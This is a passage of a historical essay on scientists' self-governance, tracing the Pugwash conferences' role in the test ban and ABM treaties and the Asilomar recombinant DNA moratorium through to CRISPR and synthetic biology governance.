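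Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, paid for the first conference and hosted it in July 1957 at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people from ten countries officially took part, including four from the Soviet Union. Among the twenty-two were Szilard, Victor Weisskopf, who had signed the 1939 telegram to Paris, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report. A twenty-third participant, the left-wing physicist Eric Burhop, agreed not to be counted so that the group would look more politically balanced.

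The *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada* (1957) said that scientists had special competence only in the technical side of atomic energy, and that their political opinions were "as diverse as those of other men". Oppenheimer's panel had said much the same in 1945. But the Pugwash group thought technical discussion was useless unless it took politics into account, and discussed both.

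### Sofas, sherry and scratch paper

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in late 1944 once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, ran Pugwash as secretary-general. A small Continuing Committee decided whom to invite, often on a member's personal recommendation. According to Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020), the aim was to pass ideas quietly to governments through political contacts, so the leaders liked to invite scientists who had them. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference.

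*Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) gives the best picture of how this felt. Freeman Dyson, a theoretical physicist at Princeton, spent four days that August at a Cambridge college in a working group on how to keep the peace in a disarmed world. The group of ten or fifteen people met in a student's room, on old leather sofas. For three days they talked freely, helped by Szilard, whose more outrageous ideas united the Russians and Westerners against him. On the fourth day the Soviet members asked for an agreed statement, which they promised to circulate at a high level in Moscow, and the discussion promptly became a diplomatic negotiation. Szilard said he would now help them write their statement, walked out, and did not return.

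The group assigned to weapons of mass destruction did worse. Its subject was close to that of the official disarmament talks in Geneva, and its members mostly defended their governments' positions. Private conversation therefore worked best on questions that diplomats were not close to settling.

Donald Brennan, an American strategist, was at the same meeting and wrote a confidential account of it, *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963). The participants and observers he listed included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, William Penney, who had led the British bomb programme, and Vasily Emelyanov, who had headed the Soviet atomic energy authority until the year before. A Soviet general had told Brennan that a commander about to lose his division might fire his nuclear weapons without permission. Brennan suggested a lock on each weapon,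 with the combination kept at a distant headquarters. The general and Emelyanov showed no interest. But the physicist Lev Artsimovich studied a sketch of the idea for half a minute, objected that the headquarters would become an attractive target, and later put the sketch in his pocket.

Brennan was sure that the sketch would reach Moscow, but he could not trace it beyond that. Historians have the same difficulty with most of Pugwash's work, though they can trace two ideas further.

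### The black boxes

Talks on banning nuclear tests had begun in 1958 and kept failing over inspection. Governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water without entering the other side's territory. Underground tests were harder to identify because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a distant seismograph. The United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union feared they would spy. In August 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, compared with the twenty the United States had suggested. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer the next year.

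In September 1962, at the Pugwash conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists signed a statement proposing a network of automatic seismic stations. Each would be a sealed, unstaffed "black box" that an international authority would periodically collect and read. Stations near earthquake zones could show that many tremors there were natural, leaving fewer suspicious events to inspect.

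Three weeks later the Soviet leader adopted the idea. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) offered to allow two or three such stations on Soviet soil and said the governments could move quickly because the scientists already agreed. An idea can rarely be traced so easily from a conference to a head of government.

In October, Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that the idea deserved "intensive development", but that his scientists wanted many more stations, and inspections as well. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament in November that a useful network would need a very large number of boxes, and that someone might interfere with them (Hansard, 1962). Khrushchev then proposed three sites. Kennedy objected in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that all three lay outside the areas with the most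 earthquakes. They would help to detect tremors but do little to show which ones were natural.

The leaders could not agree on whose idea the unmanned stations were. Khrushchev thought the idea was British, while Kennedy's staff had told Kennedy it was Soviet. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the United States had suggested unmanned stations in earlier negotiations. Khrushchev also took the American signatures as a sign of official approval, and Kennedy had to tell him that the signers had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. Well-connected scientists are useful in private diplomacy partly because nobody is quite sure whom they speak for, and here that uncertainty misled a head of government. Within months Russell and Kissinger were disputing the scheme in letters to *The New York Times*. The Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 117635* describes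 a letter in which Rotblat said that the conference's records could settle the matter.

By early 1963 the Soviet Union was again offering three inspections a year. The United States had lowered its demand to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and neither would move further. That summer the two governments and Britain stopped trying to ban underground tests and agreed to ban all others. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963.

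The treaty did not include the black boxes, because it covered only tests that could be detected without them. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash Dialogue Across Divides* (2025) reports that many people credit the conferences with laying the treaty's foundations, then immediately discusses the black boxes. The boxes are good evidence that Pugwash had access to leaders, and they may have kept the two sides talking through a difficult autumn, but they were meant for a broader treaty that the governments failed to reach.

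### Baby teeth

The 1963 treaty did stop most fallout, which the public had been complaining about. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test had showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash. The whole crew fell ill and one man died. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. The same year, scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. They tested the teeth for strontium-90, a radioactive product of fission that the body stores in bones and teeth as it does calcium. Their first results, in 1961, showed the amounts rising in children born during the early 1950s. By the end of the decade they had collected about 300,000 teeth.

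The historian Lawrence Wittner, who wrote a three-volume history of the movement against the bomb, gives this kind of protest much more of the credit, and the official evidence mostly supports him. In his October message, Kennedy wrote that tests in the atmosphere, space and water increased fallout and caused "grave concern to all peoples of the world". The State Department's short history of the treaty also links its origins to public attention to fallout, as the historian John Krige notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019). The National Security Archive's summary of declassified documents lists world opinion among the concerns that shaped the American position, along with pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of the bomb to other countries.

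Scientists were also essential to the protest, since strontium in a tooth is invisible. But the St Louis group gave its results to parents, who could then put pressure on politicians, when the Atomic Energy Commission was telling families little about what was in their milk. Informing parents is much easier to reconcile with democracy than privately advising a minister. It also did not require everyone to agree about the size of the risk. The first Pugwash conference had judged the hazard from past tests small compared with natural hazards, though it wanted the tests' effects closely monitored.

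Public pressure does not explain why agreement came in 1963, when protest had been strong for years. The leaders' own experience of the Cuban missile crisis explains it better. On 28 October 1962, as the crisis ended, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote that they wanted to return to disarmament, and Kennedy named a test ban as a priority, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In December Khrushchev argued that if they could settle Cuba, they could settle the far simpler matter of testing. The crisis cannot have been the whole cause, because Kennedy had written weeks before it that a partial treaty was within reach. But in September 1962 Khrushchev had said it was impossible to sign one while the United States continued testing underground. By the next summer he had dropped this condition, and no advance in seismology accounts for the change. Soviet relations with China,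 which opposed the treaty, were also breaking down, so he had less reason to hold back.

Pugwash was not even the only private channel. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, makes a case for Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders. ("Track II" diplomacy is the kind that private citizens conduct.)

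Fallout declined after 1963, although France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Khrushchev had warned in September 1962 that a partial ban would make people wrongly believe the race was ending while both sides improved their weapons underground. His government signed a partial ban ten months later, but he was right about its effect. The United States has carried out more than twice as many tests since the treaty as it did before.

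### Why a defence might be dangerous

Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the treaty on missile defence than the test ban. The idea it was conveying was strange to most people, including most Soviet officials, and no public campaign had already made it popular.

In the 1960s the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. American arms control experts had come to think that such systems made both countries less safe. If one country defended its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through, and missiles were cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. A defence could also make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one builds a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, but if the defended country strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's missiles,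 it can stop the remaining 100. The rival knows this, so it has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

Jack Ruina, a former director of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument to Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. The Soviet scientists were unconvinced, since defending people seemed to them obviously good. The discussion continued at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group. Brennan had attended a 1962 planning meeting in Cambridge for such a group, along with Kissinger and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty.

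In June 1967 President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it angrily, saying that defence was moral and attack was not. Three years of conversation between scientists had evidently either failed to persuade him or never reached him. Yet in 1968 Moscow agreed to negotiate, and in May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It banned nationwide defences and allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The two countries later reduced the limit to one site each.

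In his study of arms control, Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard" that connected experts on the two sides. His account fits the ABM case well, because by 1972 Soviet negotiators were using an argument that had begun in an American epistemic community. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista examined the Soviet side more closely, using archives in Moscow, and argues in *Unarmed Forces* that scientists' contacts across the Cold War divide changed Soviet policy on both testing and missile defence. He adds that the closed Soviet system made it hard for outsiders to reach the leaders, but allowed a leader they did persuade to act at once. Dyson had noticed something similar in Cambridge, where his Soviet colleagues could hardly imagine a government unable to carry out its own decisions.

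The rival explanation is that the Soviet Union's bargaining position changed. In 1967 it was the only country building a defence, and Kosygin had nothing to gain by stopping. That September McNamara announced an American system, and in August 1969 a tied Senate vote allowed its successor to proceed. The Soviet Union then faced a race against a richer country with better electronics, while its own interceptors were performing poorly. This explains the timing better than Pugwash does, but it explains less well why both countries gave up nationwide defences instead of limiting missiles alone. For that choice they needed some version of the scientists' argument.

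Soviet scientists could have worked it out for themselves, and at least one had. Andrei Sakharov, who did not attend Pugwash meetings, wrote to the Soviet leadership in July 1967 urging it to accept the American proposal. It is still unclear from the archives how much conversations with foreign scientists added. Evangelista had already found less in the archives than one might hope when he gave the interview in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*. He found a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable, but Millionshchikov wrote it to persuade his government to keep supporting the group. It seems likely that Pugwash made the treaty easier to reach but was not the main reason for it.

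### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists finally got monitoring stations onto Soviet soil in 1986, twenty-four years after the black-box proposal. In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev had announced a moratorium on Soviet tests. The Reagan administration declined to join it and said that nobody could verify a complete ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that let scientists from each country monitor the other's main test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran arranged it for the Americans, and Evgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, for the Soviets. By July American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the test site at Semipalatinsk.

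A private group of scientists had obtained access that American diplomats had sought for decades, and had negotiated it themselves rather than advising their government to do so. The Soviet military still set limits, and when tests resumed in 1987 the Americans had to switch off their instruments during each one. But the stations showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign equipment beside its most secret sites, and they gave seismologists far better data on how tremors travel through the region. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a worldwide network of 170 seismic stations.

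In *The End of the Cold War*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) accepts Evangelista's argument that Gorbachev's moratorium came at least partly from scientists and other outsiders, since the Soviet defence and foreign ministries were not producing such ideas. The moratorium is also the clearest example of Evangelista's point about a closed system. Gorbachev listened to Velikhov, and he could order a halt to testing more easily than any American president could have.

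### Whose scientists?

Participants in Pugwash were supposed to speak as individuals, but archival studies edited by Alison Kraft and Carola Sachse cast doubt on whether many of them did. The Chinese Communist Party chose its delegates more for political reliability than for scientific knowledge, told them what line to take, and questioned them when they returned. China stopped attending in 1964, the year it tested a bomb. Soviet officials controlled who could come from both the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia. In 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged the Continuing Committee not to discuss the Soviet invasion of the previous year. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended.

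Western governments used gentler methods. For a time in the early 1960s, the State Department barred some American scientists who advised the government on arms control from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet colleagues through Pugwash. West Germany's chancellor was content for Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to represent the country because he trusted him to uphold its interests. Krige observes that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, needed no instructions because he could be relied on to express the views then current in Washington.

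This weakens the claim that Pugwash stood above politics, but not the claim that it was useful, since a fully independent Soviet delegate would have had nobody in Moscow to report to. It did make the delegates less accountable to the public and to most other scientists, who could not influence them as governments could, because the meetings were private and a committee chose the guests. The Japanese delegates probably came closest to speaking for their public. In the 1960s they objected that American and Soviet members had accepted nuclear deterrence as the basis for discussion, and some of the Japanese considered this a betrayal of Russell and Einstein's manifesto.

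American conservatives had the opposite complaint. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a report claiming that communists were exploiting the conferences. It discussed Eaton at length, as he had compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television and accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. By then the scientists had distanced themselves from him. They found other funders, announced that he was only a guest, and wrote an official history that credited him only with supplying money and hospitality. Suspicion in Washington eased when Kennedy took office and some of the participants became his advisers.

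In 1995 Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics. Evangelista recalls that the organisation was then "hardly a household word". Officials trusted Pugwash because it was discreet, but its discretion also left most citizens with no opinion of it.

### What is left of the treaties

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force, but the comprehensive treaty of 1996 has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1998 and 2025.

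The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave it because he wanted defences against small attacks from countries such as North Korea, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. In 2018 President Putin presented new long-range weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defence, roughly the reaction Ruina and Gell-Mann had predicted in Udaipur. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a missile defence system for the whole United States, which the treaty would have forbidden.

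The physicist Zia Mian (2019) noted that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987 and abandoned in 2019, had also lasted about thirty years. He warned that if New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, ended, the two countries would have no agreed limit on their arsenals for the first time since 1972. They extended it once, in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired without a successor on 5 February 2026. By then the world's stockpile had fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000, most of them American or Russian.

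## Asilomar and recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists who became worried about their own experiments in the early 1970s could decline to do them, whereas the scientists at Pugwash could stop a nuclear test only by persuading a government. In July 1974, eleven of these biologists asked colleagues worldwide to join them in postponing certain recombinant DNA experiments.

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts DNA from two organisms with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence. Many of these enzymes leave short overhanging ends, which stick to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A toad gene, for example, will then join a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. The researcher puts the enlarged ring into a bacterium, whose descendants all carry copies of the toad gene. With this method, biologists could finally get enough of a single gene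 to study it properly.

Recombinant DNA experiments usually used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Biologists feared that an altered strain might escape, settle in people, and spread a gene for cancer or antibiotic resistance, with no way to recall it. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner's warning that accidents in this field, unlike car accidents, "are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

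### From a telephone call to a moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. After consulting other scientists, Berg put off the part of the experiment that involved *E. coli*. Fredrickson (1991) bases his account of these events, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, on archives. He was not a neutral historian, because he had directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, from 1975 to 1981.

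By 1973 the technique had become much easier. Herbert Boyer in San Francisco and Stanley Cohen at Stanford had joined two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and *E. coli* had copied the combined plasmid. After Boyer spoke about the work at a conference that June, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and to publish their request. The academy turned to Berg, who invited six colleagues to a meeting in April 1974. He later recalled Norton Zinder saying there that "if we had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do these experiments.

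*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a new ability to resist antibiotics or make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The paper, soon known as the Berg letter, also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and it proposed an international meeting for early 1975. The signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

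Not everyone who signed the letter did so purely out of alarm. Cohen, who worked on plasmids, learned that no plasmid expert had been at the April meeting. He feared the letter would single out his field and threatened to write a rival one. Berg then asked him to sign the original.

The biologists' case was modest for a vanguard argument. They proposed a moratorium on a few experiments, named the meeting that would reconsider them, and asked a government agency for rules. Time's *Doomsday* compared the moratorium with the physicists' attempt to stop publication in 1939, but the biologists had no need for secrecy because the danger came from doing the experiments, not from reading about them. They therefore could not claim, as Szilard had, that public debate would spread the danger.

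### Who came, and what they left out

The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg had the final say over the invitations. About 90 went to Americans and 60 to scientists from twelve other countries, nearly all of them leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended after agreeing not to file stories until the meeting ended. A few lawyers came to advise, but nobody represented the public, laboratory technicians or environmental groups.

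The expertise at Asilomar was lopsided. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little. He later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

On the third day the organisers handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, several of them molecular biologists at Harvard and MIT. The group argued that the profession could not regulate the technique wisely on its own, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Berg had invited Jonathan Beckwith, one of the signatories, but he did not attend.

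The agenda excluded ethics and biological weapons. Many people thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had dealt with weapons, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a large secret programme, and Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. Participants also said little about money. A few weeks before the conference, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Cobb thinks that if the application had become public, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich.

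The discussion was bad-tempered. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions a panel had proposed. On the third evening, a law professor described what courts might do to scientists whose bacteria hurt someone, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up writing their rules. His warning made the scientists take the matter more seriously. The organisers stayed up all night drafting a statement, and on the last morning Berg called for a show of hands as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he had not seen the final wording.

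### Matching containment to risk

The central principle of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that the precautions for an experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement set out four levels of precaution.

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
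| Low | New kinds of organism unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | No sucking up liquids by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes spray |
| Moderate | A real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Air pressure that keeps germs in, gloves, weakened bacteria |
| High | Potentially severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested bacteria |

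The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Brenner had argued at the meeting that biologists should not rely on walls and air filters alone, and should work with strains that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH later required that no more than about one in 100 million cells of such a strain be able to maintain the foreign DNA in ordinary conditions. At that rate, if a million cells escaped, the expected number of dangerous survivors would be 0.01.

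Berg and colleagues still considered some experiments too risky for any existing laboratory. They wanted scientists to put off cloning DNA from the most dangerous germs, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. For everything else, they wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as evidence came in.

The rules did change, though not quickly. NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. By then Anderson and another British scientist had published evidence that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, did badly in the human gut. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was in no serious danger of becoming an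 epidemic germ. The same year biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium that picked up such a gene by accident would seldom make a working protein from it. NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that they had put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments. Nuclear secrecy, which had also begun as a temporary precaution, had no comparable test of whether it was still necessary.

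### "Refrain from using the alphabet"

The scientists left Asilomar believing they had reassured the public. According to Time, newspapers that had ignored the subject now printed scare stories, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later. He complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

The most serious challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for this research. The council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, opposed the plan. In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room were laypeople who did not understand the scientists' abbreviations. At a second hearing on 7 July, the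 council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the two highest levels of containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also voted to set up a citizen review board.

The city manager, who chose the members, explained in a letter published by the City of Cambridge (1976) that he had decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because it would tend to create antagonism. He appointed people with no experience of biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and ran their proceedings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation.

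The board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. The council made nearly all of the board's recommendations law in February 1977, and even Vellucci voted for them. The biologist George Wald, a fierce opponent of the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, told The Harvard Crimson that the board's work impressed them.

The Cambridge board's decision counts against the view that laypeople are too slow or too frightened to decide such things. The board took less time than the biologists had taken between the Berg letter and Asilomar, and it came to much the same conclusion. Its task was easier, though, because NIH had already written the rules. The city asked the board only whether work at the second-highest containment level might harm public health in Cambridge, not whether the technique was worth having or who should profit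 from it.

### The failed bills of 1977

NIH's guidelines were a condition of its grants and did not bind private companies. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a bill that would have covered everyone. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a federal commission would license and inspect laboratories, and scientists who broke the rules could lose their licence and be fined up to $10,000 a day for each violation. For a time it seemed likely that biology would get a regulator like the Atomic Energy Commission.

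Many biologists fought back, including some who had started the debate. Zinder, who had called for guts in 1974, lobbied furiously against a restrictive bill in New York, which the governor vetoed in the summer of 1977 as an attack on academic freedom. Berg complained to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", according to the magazine Distillations. The federal legislation died in a House committee. Scientists' lobbying contributed to its defeat, but Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) also blames a feud between the committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee shaping the bill. Congress never passed a general law on recombinant DNA research.

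### Restraint, false alarm or evasion?

Berg thought the conference was a great success, arguing in *Nature* in 2008 that it had allowed geneticists "to push research to its limits without endangering public health". Watson came to disagree, and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of.

No recombinant organism has caused an epidemic, but both men would have predicted that, so it barely helps settle the question. Suppose the danger was real, careless research would have had a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and containment cut this to 0.3%. The chance of no disaster is then 99.7%, compared with 100% if the danger was imaginary. Someone who started out 50% confident that the danger was imaginary should therefore end up about 50.1% confident.

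The years after NIH relaxed the rules are more informative, because containment explains less of the safety in that period. If NIH had removed all precautions, the same 30% risk would have left a 70% chance of no disaster, and the undecided observer should move to about 59%. The direct tests of *E. coli* are even better evidence. Together, they make it likely that most of the experiments were much less dangerous than the Berg letter warned they might be. They are weaker evidence about the most dangerous experiments, which remained under tight control.

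Whether the biologists acted sensibly is a separate question from how dangerous the work was. Fredrickson insisted that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of accidents, since nobody in 1975 could have known about it. Given what the biologists knew, delaying two kinds of experiment for seven months seems reasonable. The restrictions that followed hindered research more, because many researchers had to wait for scarce high-containment laboratories to do work that turned out to be harmless.

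Other critics focus on who got to define the danger. The philosopher Sheldon Krimsky, who sat on the Cambridge review board, argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the organisers had controlled who took part, what could be discussed and how dissent was handled. He thought they could have asked health organisations to nominate experts or invited groups concerned with safety at work, although he admitted that they might then have lost control of the issues. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright extended the criticism to the later evidence. In her account, the consensus that the work was safe came from a narrow question about whether K-12 could start an epidemic, and scientists and their lobbyists then presented the answer as if it showed that the whole field was safe.

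Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha, who study the relations between science and democracy, made the broadest version of this case in *CRISPR Democracy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015). They argued that scientists put themselves in charge of the subject by reducing it to accidental escapes from laboratories, the risk they knew best. Self-regulation was, in their account, a successful tactic for avoiding legislation. But the questions the conference had left out, about deliberate release, patents and corporate power, came back in the long fight over genetically modified crops. The 1975 statement did warn, in a single sentence, of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture, but it proposed little to deal with them.

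There is good evidence that the organisers wanted to avoid regulation. In 1974 David Baltimore, one of the organisers, described the coming meeting as a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). At Asilomar, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg said he was worried that the recommendations might turn into legislation. But this motive does not explain how the affair began. Berg put off his own experiment in 1971, when no legislator had heard of it, and scientists who wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to have announced a possible cancer epidemic at a press conference. The critics' account fits the lobbying of 1977 much better than it fits the Berg letter.

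They are also right that the conference was narrow, though a wider one might have produced nothing. A non-scientist who had attended brought many of its leaders back in 2000, along with ethicists, historians and officials. He wrote in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that the group agreed the original meeting had succeeded only because the organisers limited it to safety.

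### Why researchers complied

The moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This was surprising in such a competitive field, especially since an earlier and smaller agreement had failed. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had made hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. From about 1972, NIH shared them only with researchers who signed a promise to take precautions, but a number of those researchers broke it.

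The most important difference between Asilomar and Szilard's effort in 1939 was control over research funding. NIH was the largest source of funds for American molecular biologists and also supported some European laboratories. It paid for most of the Asilomar conference and made the results a condition of its grants the day after the conference ended. A researcher who defied the rules risked losing their laboratory. Other governments had similar power at home, and in the summer of 1974 the French agency that reviewed research grants used it to impose the moratorium. Szilard had no such power over Joliot and could only send him cables.

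The field was also small. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that because a "very tiny number of people" did this work, it was possible in a way to keep things under control. Those people knew each other and knew when the pause would end. There was not yet a fortune to be made, and compliance became less perfect once there was. In early 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again with an approved one.

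### Gene editing and He Jiankui

In 2012 biologists announced CRISPR, a method of editing genes that was cheap and precise enough for thousands of laboratories to use. Altering human embryos, and so making genetic changes that would pass to later generations, became realistic. In March 2015 a group that included Berg and Baltimore urged scientists not to attempt this in patients for the time being. That December the American, British and Chinese science academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the method was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour.

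Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha had objected to the plan for a summit. They argued that the human genome belongs to everyone and that experts should not decide in advance which questions the public may discuss. The requirement for consensus partly addressed their objection, but a 2017 report from the American academies dropped it, accepting that clinical trials might go ahead under strict conditions that did not include public agreement.

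In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, although doctors had simpler ways of protecting the children from infection. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning, and none had stopped him. In December 2019, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

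Wider public discussion would probably not have stopped He Jiankui. He understood what his colleagues wanted, since the summit's statement was public and he worked in secret. But no funder had the kind of control over him that NIH had over researchers in 1975. He had founded companies, the tools were cheap, and he needed only a few willing couples and a clinic. It was a plain case of the unilateralist's curse. Berg took a firmer position than he had before, and in 2019 he joined a call for governments to commit publicly to a moratorium on heritable editing. Most countries now prohibit it by law, and a third summit in 2023 again opposed it.

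### Two memories of genetic engineering

American and British institutions drew different lessons from the past when synthetic biology, which tries to make organisms as easy to design as machines, emerged in the 2000s. *From “Experiments of Concern” to “Groups of Concern”* (2020) finds that Americans consistently referred to Asilomar and self-regulation when discussing how to govern the field. The British usually referred to the public revolt against genetically modified crops.

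The British memory caused much anxiety about the public. Marris (2015), in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*, calls this anxiety "synbiophobia-phobia", a fear of the public's fear of synthetic biology. In 2009, a British research council's analysis of synthetic biology listed public perceptions and fears as the main threat to the field. Yet the public showed little sign of panic. In a 2013 American survey, 61% wanted the research to move forward and 34% wanted a ban until people understood the risks better.

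In 2010 two British funders paid for a more careful exercise, in which 129 members of the public met three times for a total of 14 hours. Their main questions included "What is the purpose?" and "How do you know you are right?" Marris argues that they were asking who sets the direction of research and on what grounds, and that scientific institutions mistook this for a request for better risk rules and nicer-sounding applications. She took part in several of the official bodies she criticises, so her reading of them is not neutral. But the public's questions, which setting safety levels cannot answer, resemble those Science for the People asked in 1975.

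### The anniversary meeting of 2025

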